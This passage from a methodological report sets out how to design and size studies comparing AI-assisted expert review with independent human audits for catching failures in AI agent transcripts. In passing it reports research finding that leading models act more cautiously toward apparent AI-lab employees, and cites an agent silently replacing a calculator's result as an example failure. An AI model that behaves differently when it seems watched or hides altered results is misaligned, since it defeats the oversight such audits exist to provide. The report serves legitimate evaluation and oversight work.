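| Unfamiliar, recent | Incidents discovered after the company fixed the evaluator | 10 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar, planted in secret | Three teams, each planting ten failures | 30 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar, natural | Failures confirmed by logs, tests or complaints | 20 | 10 |
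| Matched sound cases | A sound run of the same task for each failure | 120 | None |
| Ordinary sound cases | Random passages cleared by two adjudicators | 120 | None |

The 80 unfamiliar failures cover 34 kinds, because 80 examples of one kind would test the evaluator on only one new kind of failure. Half of the familiar, held-out and secretly planted failures should be omissions. The company can't set this proportion for the natural and recent failures, because it has to use the ones it finds. Whether 80 failures are enough depends on the size of the difference the company wants to detect.

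For each unfamiliar failure, the company records the results of the first two novelty checks. If the evaluator's underlying model named the failure when asked for possible problems, the failure stays in the set and is labeled as named by the model. The company can then report separate results for failures that are missing only from the prompt and failures that the model also didn't name.

No reader should see both a failure and its matched sound case, since comparing them would reveal the answer. The company can make two versions of the set, each containing 60 failures, the matched sound cases for the other 60, and half of the ordinary sound cases. That gives each reader 180 passages, or about 36 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A third of the passages contain a failure, a far higher share than in normal use. Because people miss more failures when failures are rare, the detection rates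 will probably be higher than in a real audit.

If 66% to 86% of candidates pass adjudication, as in *Tampered ML*, the company needs roughly 140 to 180 candidates to end up with 120 failures. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* reported spending a median of 29 minutes on a question. At that pace, two adjudicators per candidate would need about 135 to 175 hours, not counting the time to settle disputes and clear the ordinary sound cases.

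The two adjudicators will miss some failures in those ordinary cases. If 2% of random passages contain a failure and each adjudicator independently finds a quarter of the failures, one or two of the 120 cleared passages will still contain one. That is too few to distort the false-alarm rate much, and the review of unexpected findings may catch them.

The company should keep the set off any service that might train on it, and replace the unfamiliar failures after using them to improve the evaluator. Litvak published his planted errors, acknowledging that they would no longer work as a test, because he thought the method mattered more and that others could repeat it with new papers. The company can publish its procedure but keep the cases private, and save some for the evaluator's next version.

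## Choosing the groups to compare and keeping them independent

Once the test set and its answer key are ready, the designer has to decide who examines which cases, with what help and for how long. Comparing only experts with AI and experts without it can't show why the assisted experts found more failures. They might have done so because the AI helped them look, because they spent longer on each case, or because the AI found everything and they merely passed it on.

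A study can separate these explanations by comparing five groups: experts working alone, experts who see the AI's findings from the start, experts who see the findings only after answering alone, the AI evaluator alone, and pairs of experts working without AI.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AI from the start, against expert alone | Does the usual way of working with AI find more failures? |
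| Answering first and then seeing the AI's findings, against answering first and then continuing alone | Does the AI add more than a second look would? |
| Answering first, against AI from the start | Does the order matter? |
| Expert with AI, against AI alone | Does the expert find anything extra, or only remove false alarms? |
| Expert with AI, against two experts | Is the AI a better addition than another person? |

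Pairs of experts are easy to leave out of the comparison, but including them can change the conclusion. In an earlier example, an expert alone found 24% of failures and an expert with AI found 38%. Two experts who pooled their separate reports would find 42% if their misses were independent, so a second expert would help slightly more than the AI. But if the same half of the failures were impossible for either expert to find, and each independently found 48% of the rest, the pair would find only 36%, slightly less than the expert with AI.

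Radiologists face a similar choice with aids that mark suspicious areas on scans. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US FDA's non-binding guide to testing such aids, treats unaided reading as generally the most relevant comparison. For aids meant to act as a second reader, it lists reading by two clinicians as another possible comparison.

The designer can form pairs without recruiting extra people by pooling the reports of any two experts who each read the same cases alone. Six experts make 15 overlapping pairs. Pooling also combines the two experts' false alarms, which the designer has to count in the comparison.

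### A second look, with and without AI

An expert who answers first and then sees the AI's findings looks at the case twice, and the second look could help even without the AI. The FDA warns that researchers can confuse the effect of an aid with the effect of extra time.

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment that controls for time spent reviewing. Experts will first list the major problems in each of ten research manuscripts. Fifty students from one laboratory will then each review four of the manuscripts and submit a first review that they cannot change. After that, half will see AI feedback, while the other half will continue without AI for the same length of time. Everyone in the AI group who reviews a given manuscript will receive the same list of criticisms, with no overall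 score or recommendation.

Locking the first review lets the researchers count losses as well as gains. They will record every problem that a student correctly identified at first and later dropped or played down without good reason. Comparing only the final reports would hide these losses if the AI feedback led students to report as many new problems as they dropped.

The plan has not yet produced any evidence. Yao and colleagues call it preregistered, but they also say it has yet to be registered, and in August 2026 they had neither ethics approval nor participants. They call the study a pilot that cannot establish equivalence to expert review. Earlier experiments suggest that answering before seeing AI feedback protects people from over-reliance, but this study can't test that because it has no group that sees the feedback from the start.

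People who expect AI help later may put less effort into their first answer, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. FDA's remedy is to randomly choose some cases to be read only without AI, and to tell readers which ones only after they have answered. Yao and colleagues will similarly hide each student's group until the student has locked the first review. But if students finish both reviews of one manuscript before starting the next, they would know their group from the second of the four manuscripts onwards. Having students complete all four first reviews before anyone sees AI feedback would prevent this. If people hold back, they will find fewer real failures in their first answers than experts who know they won't get AI help.

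### Equal time, equal money or equal coverage

Giving every group the same number of expert hours prevents a longer search from looking like a better method. This approach suits an organisation that wants to make good use of a few experts. But if one group regularly runs out of time while another finishes early, the time limit partly determines the result.

Giving each group the same budget suits a buyer choosing between an AI evaluator and more experts. It prevents an expensive method from winning only because nobody counted its cost. The designer has to count free AI use, such as the credits that OpenAI gave METR's investigators, at its normal price. Prices also change quickly, so the result may not last if doubling or halving the price of AI changes which group wins.

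With equal coverage, every group examines the same transcripts. This shows which group is better at recognising failures, regardless of how much each can read. However, it removes the AI's greatest advantage, which is that it can read everything.

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain 40 new failures, four each of ten kinds. The AI evaluator reads every transcript and flags all the failures of two kinds but none of the other eight. Experts closely read a random tenth of the transcripts and recognise half of the failures they come across. These are the average results, leaving false alarms aside:

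| What the comparison counts | Experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the 100 transcripts that both read | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0.8 of 4 (20%) |
| Failures in all 1,000 transcripts | 2 of 40 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Kinds of failure found at least once | 1.9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The experts found more failures in the shared transcripts, the AI found more in the whole collection, and the two found almost the same number of kinds of failure. The number of kinds may matter most to a developer, who can search for more examples of a failure once someone has described the first.

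A study can answer two of these questions by having all groups review the same passages, then giving each group the same number of expert hours to search a larger collection however it likes. The designer should decide beforehand which result will decide the comparison, to avoid choosing the more flattering one afterwards. Reporting both results lets readers see whether the groups rank differently on them.

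### Who reads which cases

The simplest assignment puts different people in each group, so nobody carries habits from working with the AI into working without it. But auditors differ in skill, so one group may be stronger by chance. Suppose four experts would find 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of the failures, with or without AI. If the designer randomly assigns two of them to work with AI, there is a one in six chance of picking the two best. The AI would then seem to raise detection by 15 percentage points even though it had no effect. Testing everyone without AI beforehand would reveal such an imbalance.

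Each person can instead work under both conditions, so that differences between people matter much less. Radiologists do this in multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several readers examine a set of cases under each condition. The FDA notes that having every reader examine every case gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the readers should be typical of those who do the work in practice and should not know how common the abnormality is in the set.

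*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* shows how the balancing works. Sixteen readers each received 30 of 480 prostate scans and read 15 with AI and 15 without. Four weeks later they read the same scans again, using AI only for the 15 they had first read without it. Each scan therefore had the same reader with and without AI, and any general improvement between the sessions helped both conditions equally.

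Without this balance, practice can look like an effect of the tool. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 cases with an aid, then again without it at least two weeks later. Anything they had learned from the first session would have made working without the aid look better. The mammography pilot described earlier used the opposite order, so learning would have made working with the aid look better. In a balanced study, a practice effect shows up as a similar difference between the sessions in both conditions.

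The gap between readings is meant to let people forget the cases. FDA recommends at least four weeks and says that longer may be advisable. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found 12 studies that swapped conditions in this way, with gaps from a few hours to two months. According to the review, people can remember cases for a long time, especially difficult ones, but their standards can change during a long gap.

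For new failures, no practical gap between assisted and unassisted review is likely to be long enough to keep the two independent. An expert who has noticed an agent silently replacing a calculator's result may forget the transcript but will probably remember that agents can do this, so the failure is no longer new to that expert. Each expert should therefore review some cases with AI assistance and different cases without it, with all examples of any one kind of failure in the same condition.

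Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, gave each evaluator different papers to work on with and without an AI agent. After studying CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results by running the papers' own code, they ran a small experiment on whether an agent helps people do the same work. Five evaluators made 50 attempts on 20 papers. Each evaluator worked on ten different papers in a random order, five with the agent and five without. Every paper had at least one attempt with the agent and one without. No evaluator received a paper they had come across while selecting papers for the study.

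Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 based on the reported standard error. The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 attempts without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none with it did. The experiment measured speed rather than accuracy, because nobody had verified what the right results were. The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper and may have hoped for a particular result.

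In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The study had no agent-only group, so it can't show how much the people contributed. An audit comparison would have the same gap if assisted experts mostly passed on the AI's findings. Reports that hardly differ from the AI's would be a sign of this.

The test set specified in the previous section allows a similar design. The designer divides each reader's 180 passages into halves A and B, each about 18 hours of reading, and randomly assigns readers to one of four schedules:

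| Schedule | First half of the work | Second half of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone | B with AI |
| 2 | B alone | A with AI |
| 3 | A with AI | B alone |
| 4 | B with AI | A alone |

Readers on schedules 3 and 4 might learn from the AI's findings what to look for, or get used to searching less. Either would make their results without AI differ from those of readers who started without it. If the study finds such an effect, the designer can analyze only the first half of everyone's work, which compares different people and uses half of the data. A small study could easily miss the effect, so it is worth planning to report the first-half results even if it finds none.

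The group that answers first and then sees the AI's findings should have its own readers, because seeing the findings could affect their later work without AI. Half of these readers should get extra time instead of the findings, as in the plan by Yao and colleagues. If the group's first answers show no sign of holding back, those answers also add to the evidence on experts working alone.

### Making the AI the only difference

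When two groups differ in more than one way, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two ways of using AI agents to do social science research. In one, a language model handled every stage. In the other, fixed code handled the data and calculations, and people made three key decisions. Critical failures fell from 72% of runs to 16%, but this comparison alone could not separate the effect of the fixed code from that of the human decisions. The researchers needed another 80 runs to separate them, and the results suggest that both helped.

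In an audit comparison, experts who receive the AI's findings could easily get better access to the system too. Every group should have the same transcripts and the same opportunities to question and rerun the system. Logging what each group opened and ran would reveal unequal access.

The groups should also look the same to the system. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes research by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce that found that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. If an AI evaluator approaches the system as an ordinary user and an expert approaches it as a lab employee, they may see different behaviour. Sending a few identical requests from each group's account would reveal such a difference.

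Experts working alone need a clear rule about AI tools. Nadgir and colleagues banned generative AI in the attempts without an agent, and had evaluators add a term that suppresses AI summaries to every Google search. Experts should keep ordinary search tools and scripts, because a real audit would not take those away. Researchers can check logs of the websites and programs used to see whether anyone broke the rule.

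Training matters because people who don't understand a tool may ignore its correct findings. FDA recommends practice on normal and abnormal cases from outside the test set. But the choice of practice cases can also create over-reliance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the researchers showed nine readers five examples of correct AI findings, partly to build trust in the tool. That suits a study of misplaced trust, but in an audit comparison it could raise retention (k) and lower residual detection (r), so the practice cases should include some that the AI evaluator gets wrong.

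Experts working alone need as much practice with the transcripts and the reporting form as experts working with AI. If a group is still improving steadily during the test, its practice was too short. All groups should get the same information about the test set. Readers in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* knew that their test set contained more cancers than usual, but not how many.

The AI evaluator must stay the same throughout, or readers who start later will work with a different tool. Recording the model's name isn't enough, because the software that runs the model can also affect its results. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate with one version of this software than with a later version. With the later version, the model ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much.

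The safest way to keep the AI fixed is to save all its findings before the study starts and give every assisted expert the same ones, as Yao and colleagues plan to do. But then the experts can't ask it questions, as they could in many real audits. If the study uses a live tool, someone should run it on the same practice passages before and after the study. A difference in its results larger than the usual variation between runs suggests that the tool has changed.

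### Independence from the developer

In an independent human audit, the experts don't answer to the developer and don't see the AI's findings. Researchers comparing the two methods should check each condition separately, and also check whether two evaluators tend to miss the same failures.

Independence from the developer keeps auditors from leaving failures they noticed out of the report. To make such omissions detectable, auditors can lock their notes before the developer sees a draft. Any serious finding that is in the notes but not in the published report needs an explanation. The developer also shouldn't choose the cases or the experts, or decide whether the results are published. Auditors should disclose even computing credits. Nadgir and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's agent, acknowledge credits from OpenAI.

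Close access to a developer can weaken an auditor's independence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports two objections. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise the company.

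They also object to Anthropic keeping the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the findings. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects removal decisions to be political and commercial, not technical. As a partial safeguard, someone outside the company could read the full version and confirm the reason for each removal.

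Yet auditors who keep their distance from the developer may learn too little. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. In a comparison, either all groups or none should be allowed to interview the developer's staff. Those interviewed must not know where the planted failures are or what the AI evaluator found, because they could reveal it.

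### Independence from the AI's findings and in the errors made

Experts must work without the AI's findings so that they don't search only where the AI reported failures. For the same reason, a model must not select the transcripts they read. To check for more direct leaks, the designer can look for the AI evaluator's unusual false alarms in the reports of experts who worked alone. If these false alarms appear more often there than in reports that experts locked before the AI evaluator ran, someone has probably passed the findings on.

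Two evaluators' errors are independent if, when one misses a failure, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too. Refusing the developer's money doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't change which failures an auditor can recognise. Two firms with no ties to the developer may still hire people from the same courses, work from the same list of known failures, or use the same AI model.

For instance, suppose both firms read only the transcripts that one model ranks as suspicious, and those contain 35% of the new failures. If each firm independently recognises 80% of the failures it reads, each finds 28% of the total. With fully independent errors, the two firms together would find 48%, but because they read the same transcripts, they find 34%. A third firm using the same ranking could add at most about one more percentage point. A review of the firms' finances would not reveal that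 they all depend on the same ranking.

The designer can plant failures to measure the overlap between two auditors' misses. If each auditor misses 72% of the failures and their errors are independent, about 52% will be missed by both. In the example, both miss 66%. Some failures are hard for everyone, so the designer should compare the overlap between two experts with the overlap between an expert and the AI evaluator on the same failures. If individual detection rates are similar, the pair with less overlap will find more failures together. Earlier studies suggest that people and AI share fewer mistakes than two AI systems do, but those studies did not test this on failures known to be new.

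Krywko describes a shortage of qualified auditors, which may make it difficult to find auditors with different blind spots, and notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the work of any missing role. Matching expertise would help auditors understand the system, but people with the same training as the developers may share their assumptions. A team could match the roles and still include a few people from other fields, such as a fraud investigator for an agent that makes payments.

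## Measuring, sizing and analysing the comparison

The main result is the share of unfamiliar failures that assisted experts find, minus the share that unaided experts find. A positive difference favours AI assistance over independent human audit. The second result is how much this difference changes between familiar and unfamiliar failures. A large change means that tests on familiar failures are a poor guide to results on unfamiliar ones.

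With the invented rates from the opening section, assisted experts find 78% of familiar failures and 42% of unfamiliar ones, while unaided experts find 50% of both. Assistance therefore raises the detection rate by 28 percentage points for familiar failures and lowers it by 8 for unfamiliar ones, a difference of 36 points. A company that pooled equal numbers of both kinds of failure into one score would conclude that assistance adds 10 points.

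### False alarms, severity and hours

A group can raise its detection rate just by reporting more passages, so a study should also report false alarms and hours worked. Suppose a study with these rates uses 56 failures of each kind and 224 sound passages. Reading a passage takes 12 minutes and checking a report takes 30. Experts wrongly report 5% of the sound passages when working alone and 10% when working with AI.

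| | Experts alone | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures found, of 56 | 28 | 44 |
| Unfamiliar failures found, of 56 | 28 | 24 |
| False alarms, of 224 sound passages | 11 | 22 |
| Hours of reading | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Hours of checking reports | 33.5 | 45 |
| Hours per confirmed failure | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Hours per confirmed unfamiliar failure | 3.60 | 4.68 |

AI-assisted evaluation appears to take slightly fewer hours per failure found, but this advantage disappears when the company counts only unfamiliar failures. Both figures would be much higher in a real audit, where failures are rarer than in these passages, a third of which contain one.

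An average cost can also hide what a method adds to one already in use. Litvak calculated that each planted error caught cost about four cents with GPT-5.5 and $8.77 with Refine.ink, a commercial tool. Yet Refine.ink caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. For someone who already uses GPT-5.5, the relevant figure is the cost of each additional error caught. Neither price includes the time people would need to weed out false alarms.

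The study should report detection of severe failures separately, because the extra problems that developers reported with ChatGPT's help tended to be minor. Adjudicators should rate each failure's severity before they know who found it. A single severity-weighted score is riskier, because which group scores higher can depend on the weights.

Measuring false alarms takes many sound cases. For example, showing that assistance raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% takes about 437 sound cases, if each is read once with AI and once without. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* had only 29 cases without the feature its readers were looking for, and the 95% confidence intervals for how often readers correctly cleared them were 17 to 34 percentage points wide.

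### How many failures the study needs

Suppose that one assisted expert and one unaided expert examine each failure. Failures that both find, or both miss, favour neither method, so the comparison depends on the failures that only one of them finds. If d is the share of such failures and D is the difference between the two detection rates, the study needs

n = (1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − D²))² / D²

failures. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size D. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, an online calculator, uses this formula and credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor.

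If the two experts' detections are independent, d, the proportion of failures that only one of them detects, can be calculated from their detection rates. For familiar failures, with rates of 0.78 and 0.50, d is 0.78 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.22, or 0.50. The difference between the rates, D, is 0.28, and the study needs about 48 failures. For unfamiliar failures, with rates of 0.42 and 0.50, d is again 0.50, but D is only 0.08, so the study needs about 611.

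Assuming independence is usually cautious, because both experts will miss some failures that are hard for everyone. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, d can lie between the difference itself and the value d would have under independence. That puts the first requirement between 26 and 48 failures and the second between 96 and 611. d could exceed the upper limit if AI assistance led people to find exactly the failures that unaided experts miss.

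A pilot can narrow the range, but the difference assumed in the sample size calculation has to be consistent with the pilot data. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* used a pilot of 30 cases to plan a comparison of AI diagnoses. It assumed a difference of 18 percentage points and arrived at a sample size of 156 cases. In the pilot, however, one model alone was right in seven cases and the other alone in four, a difference of only 10 points, which would have required about 440 cases. A pilot of 30 is also too small to estimate d, the share of discordant cases, precisely, since 11 discordant cases are compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

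The same researchers raised their requirement because they planned six comparisons, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The design in the previous section has five comparisons, and treating them all as equally important would raise the number of familiar failures needed from 48 to 72. The study can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance and reporting the other four as secondary.

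### Why a shrinking benefit is easier to show than harm

To show that the benefit differs between familiar and unfamiliar failures, the study compares two differences, 0.28 and −0.08. Each has its own sampling error, and the variances add up:

n of each sort = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4216 + 0.4936) / 0.36²

The two numbers in the bracket are d − D² for familiar and unfamiliar failures. The comparison needs about 56 failures of each kind, or 112 in all, compared with 611 to show the harm. It needs fewer despite the extra sampling error because the change of 36 points is 4.5 times the harm of 8 points, and the required number falls with the square of the effect.

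A study of this size would typically estimate the change at 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.61. The interval for unfamiliar failures alone would run from about −0.26 to 0.10. The company would learn that it cannot rely on the benefit it measured on familiar failures to carry over to unfamiliar ones, which is enough for many decisions. It would not learn whether assistance does harm on unfamiliar failures.

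This advantage depends on the benefit reversing. Statisticians usually warn that a difference between two groups' effects is harder to detect than the average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, in a balanced experiment, the estimated difference has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting the difference therefore takes 16 times the sample needed for the average effect if the difference is half as large, four times if the two are equal, and the same sample if the difference is twice as large. With the invented rates, the average effect is 10 points and the difference is 36, so detecting the difference takes an unusually small sample.

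The problem returns at more moderate rates. In the example based on published studies, assisted experts found 38% of unfamiliar failures and unaided experts found 24%. Showing that 14-point benefit takes about 173 failures. Showing that it is smaller than a 28-point benefit on familiar failures takes about 336 familiar and 336 unfamiliar failures. For this reason, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* recommends sample sizes separately for effects that reverse, disappear or only weaken.

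Researchers sometimes conclude that assistance helps less on unfamiliar failures because its benefit was significant only on familiar ones, without testing the difference between the two benefits. The blog Data Colada calls this a bad inference. Suppose the benefits are 20 points on familiar failures and 12 on unfamiliar ones, each with a standard error of 9. Only the first is significant, but the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 13, so the study provides almost no evidence that the benefits differ.

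### Many readings of the same failures

A study with 16 readers can collect hundreds of judgements on 80 failures, but it still has only 80 failures. If the AI evaluator flags a failure, all the assisted readers benefit at once. The readers also differ in how well they use AI. An analysis that treats every judgement as independent will make the result look more certain than it is. A better approximation is

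variance of the difference = F/failures + R/readers + E/paired readings

where F measures how much the benefit of AI varies between failures, R how much it varies between readers, and E the remaining chance variation. A paired reading is one judgement with AI and one without.

We can calculate F and E from the example with detection rates of 38% and 24%. Assistance raises detection from 30% to 85% on failures the AI evaluator flags, a gain of 55 points, and lowers it from 20% to 12% on those it misses, a loss of 8 points. With 35% of failures flagged, F is about 0.09 and E about 0.29. R is 0.01 if we assume that the benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 points.

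We can use these values to determine whether 80 unfamiliar failures are enough, which the worked specification left open. Assigning one reader to each combination of the four schedules and two versions of the set requires eight readers and gives each failure two readings with AI and two without. The last column assumes that the AI evaluator flags either all failures of a kind or none.

| Readers | Total reading time | Detectable difference, 80 failures of 80 kinds | Detectable difference, 80 failures of 34 kinds |
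|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288 hours | 18 points | 22 points |
| 16 | 576 hours | 14 points | 19 points |
| 32 | 1,152 hours | 12 points | 17 points |

The 80 failures are therefore too few to detect the expected 14-point difference if they come from only 34 kinds, even with 32 readers. Sixteen readers would be about enough if every failure were of a different kind. A company that can afford either more readers or more kinds of failure should choose more kinds. These figures use a normal approximation, which is somewhat optimistic for eight readers.

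Adding cases cannot make up for having very few readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* quotes advice from the statisticians Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to apply to other readers and cases. With four readers and the same R, the study could not reliably detect a benefit below 14 points, even with unlimited failures. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes standalone software for such calculations, which can replace the approximation above once a pilot has supplied the variances.

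A mixed-effects logistic regression can predict whether a reader finds a failure based on whether the reader had AI, whether the failure was unfamiliar, and the interaction between the two. It includes random effects for each reader, failure and kind of failure, and lets the benefit of AI vary between readers and between kinds of failure. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used similar mixed models to compare how often readers caught cancers with and without AI.

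Such a model works with odds, which can hide a change in the benefit. If AI doubles the odds of detection everywhere, a rate of 50% rises to 67% and a rate of 10% rises to 18%. The estimated effect would be the same in both cases, although the second gain is only about half as large in percentage points. The researchers should convert the model's predictions back into detection rates before calculating either main result.

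### Showing that one method is not worse

Someone who wants to replace an independent audit with AI-assisted evaluation only has to show that the assisted evaluation doesn't find far fewer failures, not that it finds more. A non-inferiority test checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within a margin, which is the largest loss the decision-maker would accept.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, shows how narrowly AI can pass a comparison. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared rates of interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed later. They had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65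 to 1.18. AI support passed because the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20.

The finding of non-inferiority was not based on the p-value for the difference, which was 0.41. An interval from 0.55 to 1.41 would also have shown no significant difference, but it would have been consistent with 41% more missed cancers. Small studies produce wide intervals, so treating "no significant difference" as proof of equality rewards researchers for testing too little.

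An audit comparison could easily mistake a non-significant difference for no difference. Suppose unaided experts find 19 of 80 unfamiliar failures and assisted experts find 15. With one independent reading per failure in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −18 to +8 percentage points. The result is not significant, but assistance could be reducing the number of failures experts find by about three quarters.

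The number of failures for a non-inferiority test is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − D²) / (D + M)²

where D is the true difference, assisted minus unaided, and M is the margin. If both groups find 50% independently, a margin of 10 points requires 392 failures. The number falls quickly if assistance is really better. With true rates of 38% and 24%, about 57 failures would show that assistance is not worse by 10 points, compared with 173 to show that it is better.

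A margin of 10 points may be far too wide for new failures. If unaided experts find only 24% of them, AI assistance could lose over 40% of those detections and still be within the margin. Limiting the loss to a fifth, as in the Swedish trial's relative margin, means a margin of 4.8 points. If the two methods are equally good, the study would need about 1,240 failures, which few organisations could plant and check. An organisation that can't could instead report the largest loss within its interval and let the buyer decide whether that is acceptable.

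### Failures nobody has counted

Natural failures have no answer key, but capture-recapture can estimate their total from the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose unaided experts find 40 real failures in a collection, the AI evaluator on its own finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The AI evaluator has found half of the experts' 40. If it finds half of all failures, its 30 imply a total of 60:

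total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two searches found 50 different failures, so about 10 remain unseen. With counts this small, the true total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70 even if every assumption holds. The searches must be separate, so if one is the AI evaluator, the other can't be an assisted group that used it.

The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same failures. For example, there might be 100 failures, half easy to find and half hard, with each search independently finding 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each search would then find 35 failures on average, with 18.5 in common. The formula would give a total of about 66, leaving about 15 failures unseen, when the true number unseen is about 48.

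Failures that neither search can find don't affect the estimate. If the first collection also held 40 failures of a kind that both the experts and the AI evaluator overlook, the lists would still contain 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60. Litvak considers a related correction for AI reviewers. If a system catches 10% of some type of planted error, one could multiply the number of natural errors it finds of that type by ten. He notes that this doesn't work for types that no system catches.

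Planted failures provide a partial check. If the company hides 50 in the collection and the same formula gives an estimate of only 33 for them, the two searches tend to miss the same failures, and the estimated total of natural failures is probably too low as well. The check can't show how many natural failures are of kinds nobody thought to plant.

### What a clean result rules out

If an evaluator catches all of n failures, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce no misses less than 5% of the time. An AI evaluator that catches all 30 secretly planted failures in the specification could still miss up to 10% of such failures. Those 30 belong to 15 kinds, and if the evaluator catches or misses whole kinds at a time, the limit is closer to 20%.

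The same rule applies when a search finds no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure. The trials have to be roughly independent, so 299 rewordings of one request would not be enough.

The rule also doesn't account for failures the reader overlooks. If an expert recognises only a quarter of failures, the limit is four times as high, and the rule gives no limit for failures the expert can't recognise.

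A developer may want to know the chance that the next transcript contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The Good–Turing method estimates this by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of transcripts. If eight kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 transcripts, the estimate is 0.8%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit for this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary confidence limit is wrong more often than its stated error rate if the developer checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks favourable.

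Li and colleagues tried their method on records of coding agents, stopping once the limit fell below 10%. With a correct label for every session, this took 3,045 labels on average. When an AI labelled every session and a random sample of correct labels was used to estimate its errors, it took 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. The method works only if every real failure has some chance of receiving a correct label, including failures the AI labelled as sound. Otherwise the AI could miss a whole kind of failure and the limit would not reflect it. The "correct" labels came from another AI model, so the experiment tested only the statistics. The limit also does not account for severity, so a disastrous failure could be rare enough to fall below it.

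### What to fix in advance and what to report

Before anyone reads a case, the researchers should write down the main comparison, the failures that count as unfamiliar, the rule for crediting vague reports, and the margin for any non-inferiority test. They should also choose the statistical model and decide how to treat missing readings and whether to use only the first half of each reader's work if AI use affects the second. If they plan a simple paired test, they should name the version, since *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional test has considerably less power than the alternatives. They should set the number of readers and cases, or a stopping rule that allows for repeated looks at the data. They should state which results would lead the organisation to use AI assistance, keep the independent audit, or collect more data.

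The published report should give:

- the AI evaluator's version and prompts, and the date on which they were frozen
- the numbers of failures, kinds of failure, sound cases and readers, with the readings per case and any dropouts
- the assumed rates, d, and formula behind the sample size, so that others can repeat the calculation
- detection with and without AI on familiar and unfamiliar failures, with both main results and their confidence intervals
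- unaided and assisted detection separately for the failures the AI evaluator flagged and those it missed
- how many failures both groups found, only one found, and neither found
- false alarms, detection of severe failures, and hours per confirmed failure, including the hours spent checking reports
- every departure from the plan, and the reason for it
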